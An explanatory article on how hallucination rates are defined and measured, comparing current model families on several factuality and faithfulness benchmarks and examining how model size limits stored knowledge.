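# Why hallucination rates differ across model families and distilled variants

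## What does a hallucination rate measure?

A language model hallucinates when it states something plausible but false, or something that the document it was given does not support. Every current model hallucinates, but the rates differ a great deal between developers, between one developer's large and small models, and between models of the same size that were trained differently. Published rates are hard to compare because "hallucination rate" can refer to several different fractions, and two of them can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

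*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates. It did not know the birthday, and it answered anyway. A model can improve at knowing facts without improving at declining to answer when it doesn't know, and vice versa. Much of the confusion about which models hallucinate more comes from measures that mix these two abilities in different proportions.

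### Where a model's facts come from

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text and, as a by-product, stores facts in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, describe this as lossy compression. They trained small models on invented biographies and found that the models learned in stages. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. They then stopped improving for a while as they built the circuits that link a name to its stored attributes, and only after that learned which facts belonged to which person. The network's feed-forward layers store these facts roughly like a lookup table. As soon as the models had learned anything about particular individuals, they also made overconfident predictions about unfamiliar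 people.

A birthday that appears once in the training text follows no pattern that a model could learn, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate when producing statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate when judging whether statements are valid. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this implies a minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum applies to models that match the statistics of their training text, so a model that always answered "I don't know" would not be bound by it.

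Everything after that is post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model on example answers and use reinforcement learning to reward the outputs they prefer. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta before and after this stage. The locations of its stored facts had barely moved (correlations of 0.98 or more), but the internal direction that governs refusals of harmful requests had changed. This result is only suggestive about hallucination, because refusing a harmful request differs from abstention, which means declining a factual question because the model is unsure. Kalai and colleagues suspect that post-training often discourages abstention, since most of the tests that developers optimise for give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know".

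A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a name, and usually data and methods. They need not share weights or have had similar amounts of training. For example, Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* that the original 8-billion-parameter model in Apertus, a fully open family, was trained on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), whereas the three smaller models they added were trained on 1.7 trillion.

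A lightweight variant is a cheaper member of a model family. A developer can make one by distilling a larger model, pruning it (removing parts of the network), quantising it (storing its weights at lower numerical precision), or training a small model in the ordinary way. Buyers can't tell from a product label such as "mini" which method the developer used. Developers can also combine methods, as Panferov and colleagues did when they distilled their small models and then quantised them.

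Distillation trains a student model on the output of a teacher model. That output can be text the teacher wrote or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next token. These probabilities supplied most of the training signal for the small Apertus models. Distillation is attractive because it saves computation. Panferov and colleagues produced their whole set with less than a fifth of the computation that went into the teacher.

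### False about the world, or unsupported by the document

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) counts a true answer as a hallucination if it contradicts the text that the user supplied. In its example, a document says Google was founded in 2001, and a model that has just read it gives the correct year, 1998. Answering 2001 would have been faithful to the document but false.

A hallucination can be a failure of factuality or of faithfulness. A claim is factual if it is true of the world, and an answer or summary is faithful if it stays within the documents the user supplied. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, divides hallucinations along this line, though it also counts a model as unfaithful when it ignores its instructions or contradicts its own earlier sentences.

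The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" are also common in the literature, and they cause more trouble because papers define "extrinsic" differently. Papers largely agree that an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt or the supplied text. For Kalai and colleagues, an extrinsic hallucination contradicts either the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses only the training data as the reference. It gives the example of asking a model whose training data ended in September 2023 about the latest Summer Olympics. If the model names Tokyo after the Paris games have taken place, its answer is wrong but is not a hallucination under the *HalluLens* definition.

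A decent reason for the distinction is that the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer more often will hallucinate less without learning anything new, whereas correcting an outdated answer requires newer information. But the distinction is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that nearly every developer trains on it. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) object in *HalluHard* that a model may have learned a claim from another source, so a conflict with Wikipedia need not be a conflict with the training data.

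Checking claims against the world avoids this guesswork, but it counts out-of-date knowledge as error. That tradeoff seems right for anyone who relies on the answer, since a stale date misleads as effectively as an invented one. The effect can also be small. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) grades answers against authoritative sources, and fewer than 2% of its questions depend on information that first appeared in 2025.

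Fan and colleagues argue that faithfulness tests partly measure instruction-following, or whether a model can confine itself to the supplied text when told to. The model that answered 1998 may have used better information than the document contained. A poor faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence about how often a model invents things when it works from parametric knowledge, the facts it can recall from its weights. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) similarly warns that comparing performance across hallucination benchmarks partly means comparing definitions.

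### Four outcomes and five fractions

The simplest tests consist of short factual questions that the model must answer without search. A grader, now usually another language model, compares each response with a reference answer and puts it in one of four groups. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the groups with a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partial because it is accurate but less precise than the question required. "28.0" is wrong. A response saying that the model doesn't know the exact value counts as declined.

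Some tests have no separate grade for partial answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses three grades and groups incomplete answers that don't contradict the reference answer with declined ones. A hedged guess doesn't count as abstaining, so a response that names the right footballer but adds that another man may also have scored is graded wrong, however unsure it sounds.

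Write c for the number of correct answers, p for partial, w for wrong and d for declined, with N = c + p + w + d for the total. Then:

- Accuracy = c / N
- Error share = w / N
- Conditional hallucination rate = w / (p + w + d)
- Accuracy on attempted questions = c / (c + p + w)
- Net score = 100 × (c − w) / N

Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm where Jackson and colleagues work, publishes the conditional rate as the "hallucination rate", and its current *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page uses the same formula. Bang and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", but they divide wrong answers by attempted questions. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) lists the error share under the heading "Incorrect". A reader who sees one of these percentages in a news story can't tell which it is without looking up the denominator.

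The error share and the conditional rate have a simple relation. The responses that were not correct number p + w + d, which is the same as N − c. So

w / N = ((N − c) / N) × (w / (N − c)),

or in words:

error share = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate.

A hallucination rate depends on how often the model fails to produce the right answer and how often, when it fails, it asserts something wrong instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Users will therefore see more false statements if a model knows less or if it guesses more.

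The separation is imperfect. A model that declines a question it would have answered correctly loses accuracy, and its conditional rate also falls because the declined response is added to the denominator. A lucky guess counts as knowledge. The identity still holds exactly for any set of graded answers, so readers can use it to calculate the third number when a source reports only two.

### Two models, one thousand questions

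Take two imaginary models that answer the same 1,000 questions, with no partial answers. Model A knows more. Model B declines more.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 350 |
| Wrong | 280 | 220 |
| Declined | 120 | 430 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 35% |
| Error share | 28% | 22% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 70% | 34% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 68% | 61% |
| Net score | 32 | 13 |

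A's conditional rate is about twice B's. When A doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one 70% of the time (280 out of 400), against 34% for B (220 out of 650). But A's net score is much higher, and the answers it gives are right more often, 68% of the time against 61%. Bang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as wrong answers over attempted questions, which gives 32% for A and 39% for B. From the same 2,000 responses, one reviewer could therefore correctly report that B hallucinates half as much as A, and another that B hallucinates more.

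The identity gives an error share of 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28 for A and 0.65 × 0.34 = 0.22 for B. B declines a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, but it has many more of them, so the two effects nearly cancel. If A kept its 600 correct answers and declined as readily as B, it would give about 135 wrong answers instead of 280. If B declined as rarely as A, it would give 455. These figures are idealised, since a model that becomes more cautious will usually also decline some questions it would have got right.

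The 70% and 34% rates are hard to compare because they cover different questions. A's rate is based on the 400 questions A missed, and B's on the 650 that B missed. The questions A missed are probably harder on average, because A answered more of the easy ones correctly. Comparing the two models only on questions that both missed would be a fairer test of how readily each one guesses, but this requires access to the individual responses.

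### Which measure for which use

Accuracy is the natural measure of how much a model knows, but it gives only a lower bound, because a model may hold a fact and fail to produce it. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught a small model the capitals of invented countries, always in sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y". The model then completed that sentence correctly 99.5% of the time, but never completed the list entry "- Capital of X:". A twin model, trained earlier on other facts in five different phrasings and then on the same sentences about the same countries, completed the list entry 97.7% of the time. Because the models were small and the facts fictional, the experiment shows that a model can hold a fact it fails to produce, but not how often this happens in large commercial models.

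Error share suits a setting where nobody checks the output, such as a program that fills in thousands of database fields overnight, because the number of false entries matters most there. B makes 220 false entries and A makes 280, so B is better by this measure, though it also leaves 430 fields empty.

The conditional rate matters most when declining leads to something useful. If an assistant can search the web or pass a question to a person instead of guessing, a model that reliably declines when it lacks the answer is very useful, even if it lacks many answers. Jackson and colleagues recommend models with modest knowledge and low conditional rates for this kind of work. However, the rate is a poor guide to how many errors a user will see. A model that gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 10 has a conditional rate of 80%, which is worse than A's, but an error share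 of 4%.

Accuracy on attempted questions suits a reader who already has an answer and is deciding whether to believe it. But a model could score 100% by answering only the question it was surest of, so Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, the harmonic mean of this measure and plain accuracy. They point out that the F-score can still reward guessing. With no partial answers, it equals 2c / (N + attempted questions), where c is the number of correct answers and N is the total number of questions. One more guess therefore raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current score. Model B has an F-score of about 45%, so it would benefit from any guess with a better than 23% chance of being right.

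To discourage guessing, Wei and colleagues propose giving one point for a correct answer, none for declining and minus k for a wrong one. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is greater than k / (1 + k). With k = 0 the score is plain accuracy, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues blame this incentive for the persistence of hallucination. With k = 1, which gives the net score, a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with k = 9 when it is more than 90% sure.

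The right penalty k for a wrong answer depends on the job, and the choice can change the ranking. A scores 600 − 280k and B scores 350 − 220k, so B overtakes A once a wrong answer outweighs about 4.2 right ones. At that point both scores are far below zero, and a user would do better with a model that declined every question. In this example, no value of k makes B the best choice if declining every question is an option, despite B's much lower conditional rate. B becomes attractive only if its 430 declined questions go on to a search engine or an expert.

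A model that abstains from every question scores zero on the net measure, which is higher than most models score. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have come fourth of the 36 they first tested. A net score is therefore best read alongside accuracy and the conditional rate, especially since a different model leads on each of the three in the current version of their benchmark.

### The main kinds of test

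Short questions answered without tools test recall from the weights, and the formulas above apply to them directly. Long-form tests ask for a paragraph or more, split the response into claims and check each one against evidence. Summary tests look for statements that the source text does not support. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reported its approval. Tests on supplied documents, such as the one in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), put a document in the prompt and require a long answer based only on it. In conversations with search, the model can look things up over several turns, and a judge then checks its claims.

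Some developers combine several of these measures. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) scores models separately on recall, search, supplied documents and questions about images, then merges the results into one overall score. That score can stay the same when a model improves on faithfulness but gets worse on factuality.

Bang and colleagues also use a variant of the short question that asks about things that do not exist, such as an invented animal species. The model should decline to answer or point out that there is no such animal, and any detail it supplies about the animal is a hallucination. Because no such detail can be correct, 1 − accuracy equals one, so the error share and the conditional rate are equal. The variant is therefore an unusually direct test of guessing, although a model that does well on invented animals may still guess about real but obscure ones.

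Tests of longer answers count individual claims. Fan and colleagues divide the number of hallucinated claims by the number of claims they could extract and verify, so their rate does not record how often the model declined to answer. A model can lower such a rate by writing less or by sticking to safe generalities. To guard against this, Bang and colleagues' long-form test combines the share of claims that are supported with the number of supported claims in the response, counted up to a target of 32.

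Search also makes factuality and faithfulness harder to separate. In the conversations that Fan and colleagues set up, the model has to cite sources for its claims, and a claim fails if its source does not exist or does not support it. A model that finds the right paper but misreports its contents has made a faithfulness error, and it has also given the user a false belief about the world.

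## How far apart are the vendors' current models?

Current models differ most when they have to answer from memory and don't know the answer. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a conditional hallucination rate of 4%. DeepSeek V4 Pro has a rate of about 94%, although it gets nearly the same share of the questions right. A vendor's rank also depends heavily on the task. Argon loses its lead when summarising documents, and OpenAI's models lead on a test of easy questions.

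### Answering from memory

AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each model gets one attempt at each question, without a search tool. Artificial Analysis uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to sort the responses into the four groups described earlier, and only wrong answers count as hallucinations.

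The original version had 6,000 questions. For the new version, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, repaired ambiguous ones and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two are not directly comparable. Part of the new set is also public. When Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the public and private questions at launch, net scores were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), so running only the public questions should give nearly the same ranking.

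A different model leads on each of the three main measures. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest conditional rate (4%). The formulas from the previous section give some of the figures missing from these lists.

Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. Net score is accuracy minus error share, so Fable must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly. It fails to give a correct answer on 32%, and 22 / 32 gives a conditional rate of about 69%. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the known figures are the net score and the conditional rate. If c is its accuracy in percent, then

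c − 0.11 × (100 − c) = 54,

which gives an accuracy of about 59%. Argon's net score can be no higher than the 46 that holds third place, and with a conditional rate of 4% this caps its accuracy at about 48%. The same reasoning sets limits for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Command A+, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere.

In the table, "≈" marks a calculated figure. These can be off by a few points because the published scores are rounded.

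| Model | Accuracy | Conditional hallucination rate | Error share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | ≈59% | 11% | ≈5% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | at most 66% | at most ≈53% | at most ≈18% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | ≈69% | ≈22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | at most ≈48% | 4% | ≈2–4% | at most 46 |
| Command A+ (Cohere) | at most ≈53% | 14% | ≈7–14% | at most 46 |
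| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | close to Argon's | about 94% | ≈half or more | ≈zero or below |

The comparison between Argon and DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest in the table because their accuracy is nearly equal and so can't explain the gap in hallucination rates. If each model answered 45 out of 100 questions correctly, Argon would give about 2 wrong answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro about 52. Almost all of that difference comes from what the models do when they don't know the answer.

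Fable 5.1 and Carbon differ in both respects. Out of 100 questions, Fable gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones. Excluding partial answers, about 93% of the answers Carbon gives are correct, compared with about 76% of Fable's. Under the scoring rule from the previous section, which deducts k points for a wrong answer, Fable scores higher only if k is below about 0.5. Fable is therefore the better choice for someone who can easily check answers or who loses little by being wrong, while Carbon is the better choice for most people who rely on answers without checking them.

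Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its general ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination 5%. A model like Fable therefore loses less in the general ranking than on the net score, and a buyer who looks only at that ranking could easily miss how often the model guesses.

Google, Anthropic and Cohere hold all the top-three places on net score, accuracy and conditional rate, while OpenAI, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba hold none. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but neither has a top-three place here. Both models are new, so they may be absent only because nobody had run this test on them yet.

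The first version's results, from November 2025, are more informative about some of the other vendors. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI's Grok 4 was the most accurate model, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's models had the three lowest conditional rates: Claude 4.5 Haiku at 26% or 28% (the launch article gives both figures), and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus at 48%. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times Haiku's.

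Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a hallucination rate of 51%. It beat larger models in Moonshot's Kimi K2 family on net score because it guessed less, even though Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the most accurate models with downloadable weights.

Google and Anthropic more or less swapped places within a year. Google went from one of the highest conditional rates to the two lowest, while Anthropic's most accurate model now has a rate of about 69%. I wouldn't read too much into the exact figures, because the question sets differ and Fable is not a successor to Haiku. But a vendor's reputation for caution seems to be a poor predictor of how cautious its next model will be. A later section covers how post-training can change a model this much.

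The best net scores also rose, from slightly above zero in November 2025 to Carbon's 54. Carbon's score comes from a set with the easiest questions removed, so the change in questions can't explain the improvement.

### Staying within a document

A summary test puts all the facts the model needs in the prompt. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, asks each model to summarise 7,731 articles, one at a time. The articles cover ten fields, including law, medicine, finance, sport and technology, and are up to 32,000 tokens long. Roughly half are simple, such as a news article about panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a technical manual for a computer chip.

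The prompt requires the model to use only the information in the passage, infer nothing, ignore its own knowledge and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then scores the summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, so a summary counts once whether it contains one unsupported claim or ten.

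If a model replies that it can't summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the model's hallucination rate and reports separately how many articles each model summarised. Its launch chart of the 25 best models included only models that had summarised at least 95% of the articles, which stopped a model from reaching the top by skipping the hard ones.

On this test, Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of about 12%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has one of the lowest rates, at about 4%. If both models summarised every article, Argon would produce about 930 faulty summaries and Flash about 310.

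Only the models' rankings can be compared between Vectara's test and AA-Omniscience, because the percentages have different denominators. Argon's 4% on AA-Omniscience is a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and its 12% on Vectara's test is a share of all the summaries it wrote. The two results show that the model with the lowest rate on one test can be well behind on the other, but not that Argon hallucinates three times as often when given a document.

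DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro are also different models, so their results don't show one model moving from the bottom of one list to the top of the other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is a clearer example of one model placing differently on the two tests. In results from late 2025, it had one of the lowest conditional rates on AA-Omniscience but was above 10% on Vectara's test, as were GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate on Vectara's test, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6% and did not make the top 25.

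### Why the two orders differ

To decline a question when it should, a model needs some way to tell a fact it has stored from one that merely sounds plausible. The question itself gives little help, because a request for the heating value of coal coke looks much the same to a model that has learned the number and to one that hasn't. The model has to rely on some internal signal of how sure it is, and it must have learned to decline when that signal is weak.

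Summarising a document takes a different skill, closer to careful copying. Vectara's chip manual, for example, describes a row of input pins that the device reads when it starts. One group of pins sets the order in which the device tries its start-up modes, another selects the Ethernet mode, another is reserved, and so on. A model that gives one group's function to another has hallucinated, although it had every fact it needed. It could make this mistake even with an excellent sense of what it does and doesn't know about the world.

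Knowledge can even cause errors, as in the earlier example of the model that gave the true year of Google's founding instead of the year in its document. On AA-Omniscience, such knowledge can only help.

The option to decline is also much less useful in a summary. Vectara's prompt lets a model decline a whole passage that is unreadable or insufficient, but nearly all of the passages can be summarised. When a single claim is doubtful, the model can only leave it out. Some cautious models may do this more often, but Argon's results suggest that its caution on factual questions doesn't carry over very well to summaries.

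Capable models may do badly on Vectara's test for other reasons. Their summaries may draw sensible conclusions from the text, which a reader would welcome but the prompt forbids. Their summaries may also be longer, which gives them more chances to fail. Fan and colleagues' point that faithfulness tests partly measure instruction-following applies here. HHEM may also make mistakes. A later section covers how graders affect rankings.

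I think someone choosing a model to answer questions from memory should look at AA-Omniscience, and someone choosing one to summarize contracts or medical notes should look at Vectara's test, because neither result is a good substitute for the other.

### Tests that cover both

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) tests both recall and faithfulness, so it helps check whether the disagreement comes only from comparing two organisations' methods. The suite has four parts, each with a public and a private set of questions. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, keeps the private sets and runs the models.

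The parametric part has 2,104 trivia questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which require finding several facts one after another. In one, the model has to work out who three Olympic boxers were and then add up their birth years. All models use the same search tool, so a developer with a better search engine has no advantage. The multimodal part has 1,522 questions about images, such as which genus an animal in a photograph belongs to. In the grounding part, the model has to answer based on a document it is given, and the public set has 860 examples.

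Judge models score the responses in each of the four parts, and the overall FACTS score is the average accuracy across them. A model that declines a trivia question therefore gets no more credit than one that invents an answer.

At the launch in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro came first of 15 models with an overall score of 68.8%. It made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the search part and 35% fewer in the parametric part, but its score in the grounding part fell from 74.2% to 69.0%. It also missed the top 25 on Vectara's test at about the same time. Google and Vectara used different documents, prompts and graders, yet both found Gemini 3 Pro unremarkable at staying within a text, so the low Vectara result is less likely to be a quirk of HHEM.

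SimpleQA Verified is a narrower test of recall. Google researchers made it by selecting and correcting 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, the short-question test by Wei and colleagues. A language model gives each answer one of the same three grades. Google DeepMind reports that accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which means the share of questions not answered correctly fell by about 39%. This is close to the 35% improvement in the parametric part of FACTS, so the two recall tests give similar estimates of how much knowledge the newer model gained.

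At 72.1% accuracy, the error share could be anywhere from zero to 27.9%, so the gain doesn't show whether the model became more willing to admit ignorance. The FACTS and SimpleQA Verified results are a year old, and every major vendor has since released newer models. The results are better evidence that a model can be strong in one skill and weak in another than of which vendor leads today.

*HalluHard*, by Fan and colleagues, is harder because it combines the two skills in a conversation. It starts with 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, then adds follow-up questions. A judge model searches the web and opens the cited sources, including full papers, to check whether they support the tested model's claims.

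Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the best result that Fan and colleagues reported in early 2026, but about 30% of its claims still failed. A search tool makes up for a lot of missing knowledge, so a model that only lacked facts should have done much better. In many of the remaining failures, the model cited a real source for something the source didn't contain. These errors resemble the mistakes on Vectara's test more than those on AA-Omniscience, except that the model also has to find the right document.

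The 30% can't be compared with Vectara's rates because it is a share of claims, whereas Vectara counts whole summaries. The share of conversations with at least one unsupported claim would be much higher.

### Getting easy questions right every time

The newest of the six tests, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), came out on 24 November 2026. It tests how consistently models succeed at tasks that most people find easy, not how often they hallucinate, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside hallucination benchmarks. In one task, the model is shown a photograph of coffee mugs and must count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

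The exam has 136 families of four closely related prompts, 544 in total. The researchers built them from starting prompts that at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had failed at least once in four attempts. They also wanted tasks where a failure would look absurd, which is why many of the examples resemble the AI mistakes people share on social media.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and their main score measures how consistently a model succeeds across all four prompts in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The top five models average 85.8%, and the lowest score is below 20%. If a model needs only one success in four tries, nearly every model scores close to 100%.

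The best model's 7.6% failure rate is for families of four prompts, so Rojas overstates the problem in concluding that the model still gets about one in thirteen easy questions wrong. On single prompts, the top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time. If errors were independent, a model with 98% accuracy on single prompts would get all four prompts in a family right 92% of the time, and a model with 96% accuracy would do so 85% of the time. Most of the drop in accuracy from single prompts to families among the best models is therefore roughly what independent errors would produce.

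The gap between models is still real, and it matters to anyone who wants to automate a simple task and leave it unsupervised. But it's weak evidence about hallucination, because 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception. A model that miscounts coffee mugs has stated something false, but the information it needed was in the picture. Abstention, which differs sharply between Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek V4 Pro, therefore has little to do with these errors.

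GPT-6.2 Astra's first place is thus evidence that it is consistent on easy tasks, but it doesn't show how often the model would make up answers to the obscure questions in AA-Omniscience.

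## Do smaller models hallucinate more?

Smaller models know less, and the facts they lack are mostly rare. Whether they also make more false statements depends on how readily they guess, which size doesn't reliably predict. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, OpenAI's lightweight GPT-6 Luna answers about 48% of the questions wrongly, against about 19% for the larger GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's lightweight Claude Haiku 5.5 and its Claude Fable 5.1 both answer about 22% wrongly, although Fable 5.1 answers twice as many correctly.

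### Why size limits knowledge

Each parameter, or individual weight, can store a limited amount of information. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and estimated that they can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. John Morris and colleagues later used a different method and estimated about 3.6 bits, so the usual range is 2 to 4 bits.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) gives the example of a university's founding year, which could plausibly be any of about 500 years and so takes about 9 bits to specify (log₂ 500 ≈ 9). As with birthdays, there is no pattern that would let a model store these years in less space, whereas one reasoning procedure can solve many problems.

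At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store at most about 220 million such years. The real number is far lower, because the same parameters also store vocabulary, grammar and every other skill. Xingyu Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

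Models with less capacity miss rare facts first. Training text repeats a few facts constantly but states most only a handful of times, and a larger model learns more of the rare ones. Google's open Gemma 3 models show this pattern. On Li's questions, the 1-billion-parameter version gets 81% of the easiest group right, 48% of the next, 9% of the third and about 1% of everything harder. The 27-billion-parameter version gets 98% of the two easiest groups right, 64% of the third, 36% of the fourth and 15% or less of the harder groups.

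A fact can be rare even if its subject is famous. Thousands of pages mention a well-known bridge, but few give the year it opened. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, the models Li tested got 73% of questions about names right and 47% of questions about years. For obscure subjects, they got only 30% and 26% right. So a small model may write fluently about a famous company but get its founding year wrong.

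### A test built to measure knowledge

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway, the second about the composer of the *Enigma Variations*, the fifth about the year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded, and the seventh about the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada). Most of the easy questions came from a language model. A model can't write questions about facts it doesn't know, so Li drew the questions for the harder tiers from Wikidata and from records of computer science researchers.

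Each question's tier depended on which of six "landmark" models answered it correctly. The landmarks range from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answered it correctly and the second did not. Questions that no landmark could answer went into the seventh tier. Li dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, assuming they were ambiguous.

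Li then ran 201 models. Another model graded the answers, and a model's score is its average accuracy over the seven tiers. For 93 open models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the best-fitting line is

accuracy (%) ≈ 24 + 16 × log₁₀(parameters in billions).

A model with 1 billion parameters should score about 24% for accuracy, one with 10 billion about 40%, one with 100 billion about 56% and one with a trillion about 72%. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91) among models from 19 developers.

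Some of that tightness comes from the design, because Li kept only questions on which the larger landmarks did at least as well as the smaller ones. The design also partly sets the slope. The largest open landmark is four tiers above the smallest and about 2,000 times its size. If every model knew exactly the tiers up to its own size, that spacing alone would give about 17 points per tenfold increase in size. The 16-point figure therefore depends on this set of questions, and another test could give a quite different slope.

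The link is real, though. On SimpleQA, whose questions weren't selected this way, size accounts for 90% of the variation among the ten open models with published scores. In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found an even closer fit for rare facts within a single model family.

### The outside check

Li's first version used the line in reverse, to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from their scores. It estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, a number that spread on Twitter. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious faults.

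One fault was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for every wrong answer, which should have pushed small models that guessed a lot far below zero on the hard tiers. Li's code raised these negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. This made small models look better than they were and flattened the line, which makes size estimates at the top larger. The other fault was in the questions. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

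Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC don't believe that number either, and treat the drop as evidence that the method can't reliably estimate the size of closed models. Li replied that AI agents had generated the paper, code and data in about four days without any review, and agreed that giving a single estimate wasn't honest. The revised version removes 89 questions, drops the penalty for wrong answers and gives ranges. The range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 17 trillion across its variants, which is too wide to be very useful.

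The penalty also changes which models seem to know more. Without a penalty, Li's method estimates that GPT-4.1 has 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 has about 0.5 trillion. With a penalty of two points per wrong answer, the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion. The models' answers are the same in both cases, but the estimates change because GPT-4.1 guesses on questions that Opus 4.7 declines to answer.

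Plain accuracy avoids most of this problem, though a model that declines questions still gets a lower score. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it scored like a model with 181 billion when it answered without thinking first, largely because it declined so many questions.

### New small models don't know more than old ones

Small models have improved very quickly on reasoning tests. According to the "densing law", a trend reported by researchers other than Li, the model size needed for a given level of capability halves about every 3.5 months. If the same held for facts, accuracy on Li's questions should rise by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size, or 15 points a year.

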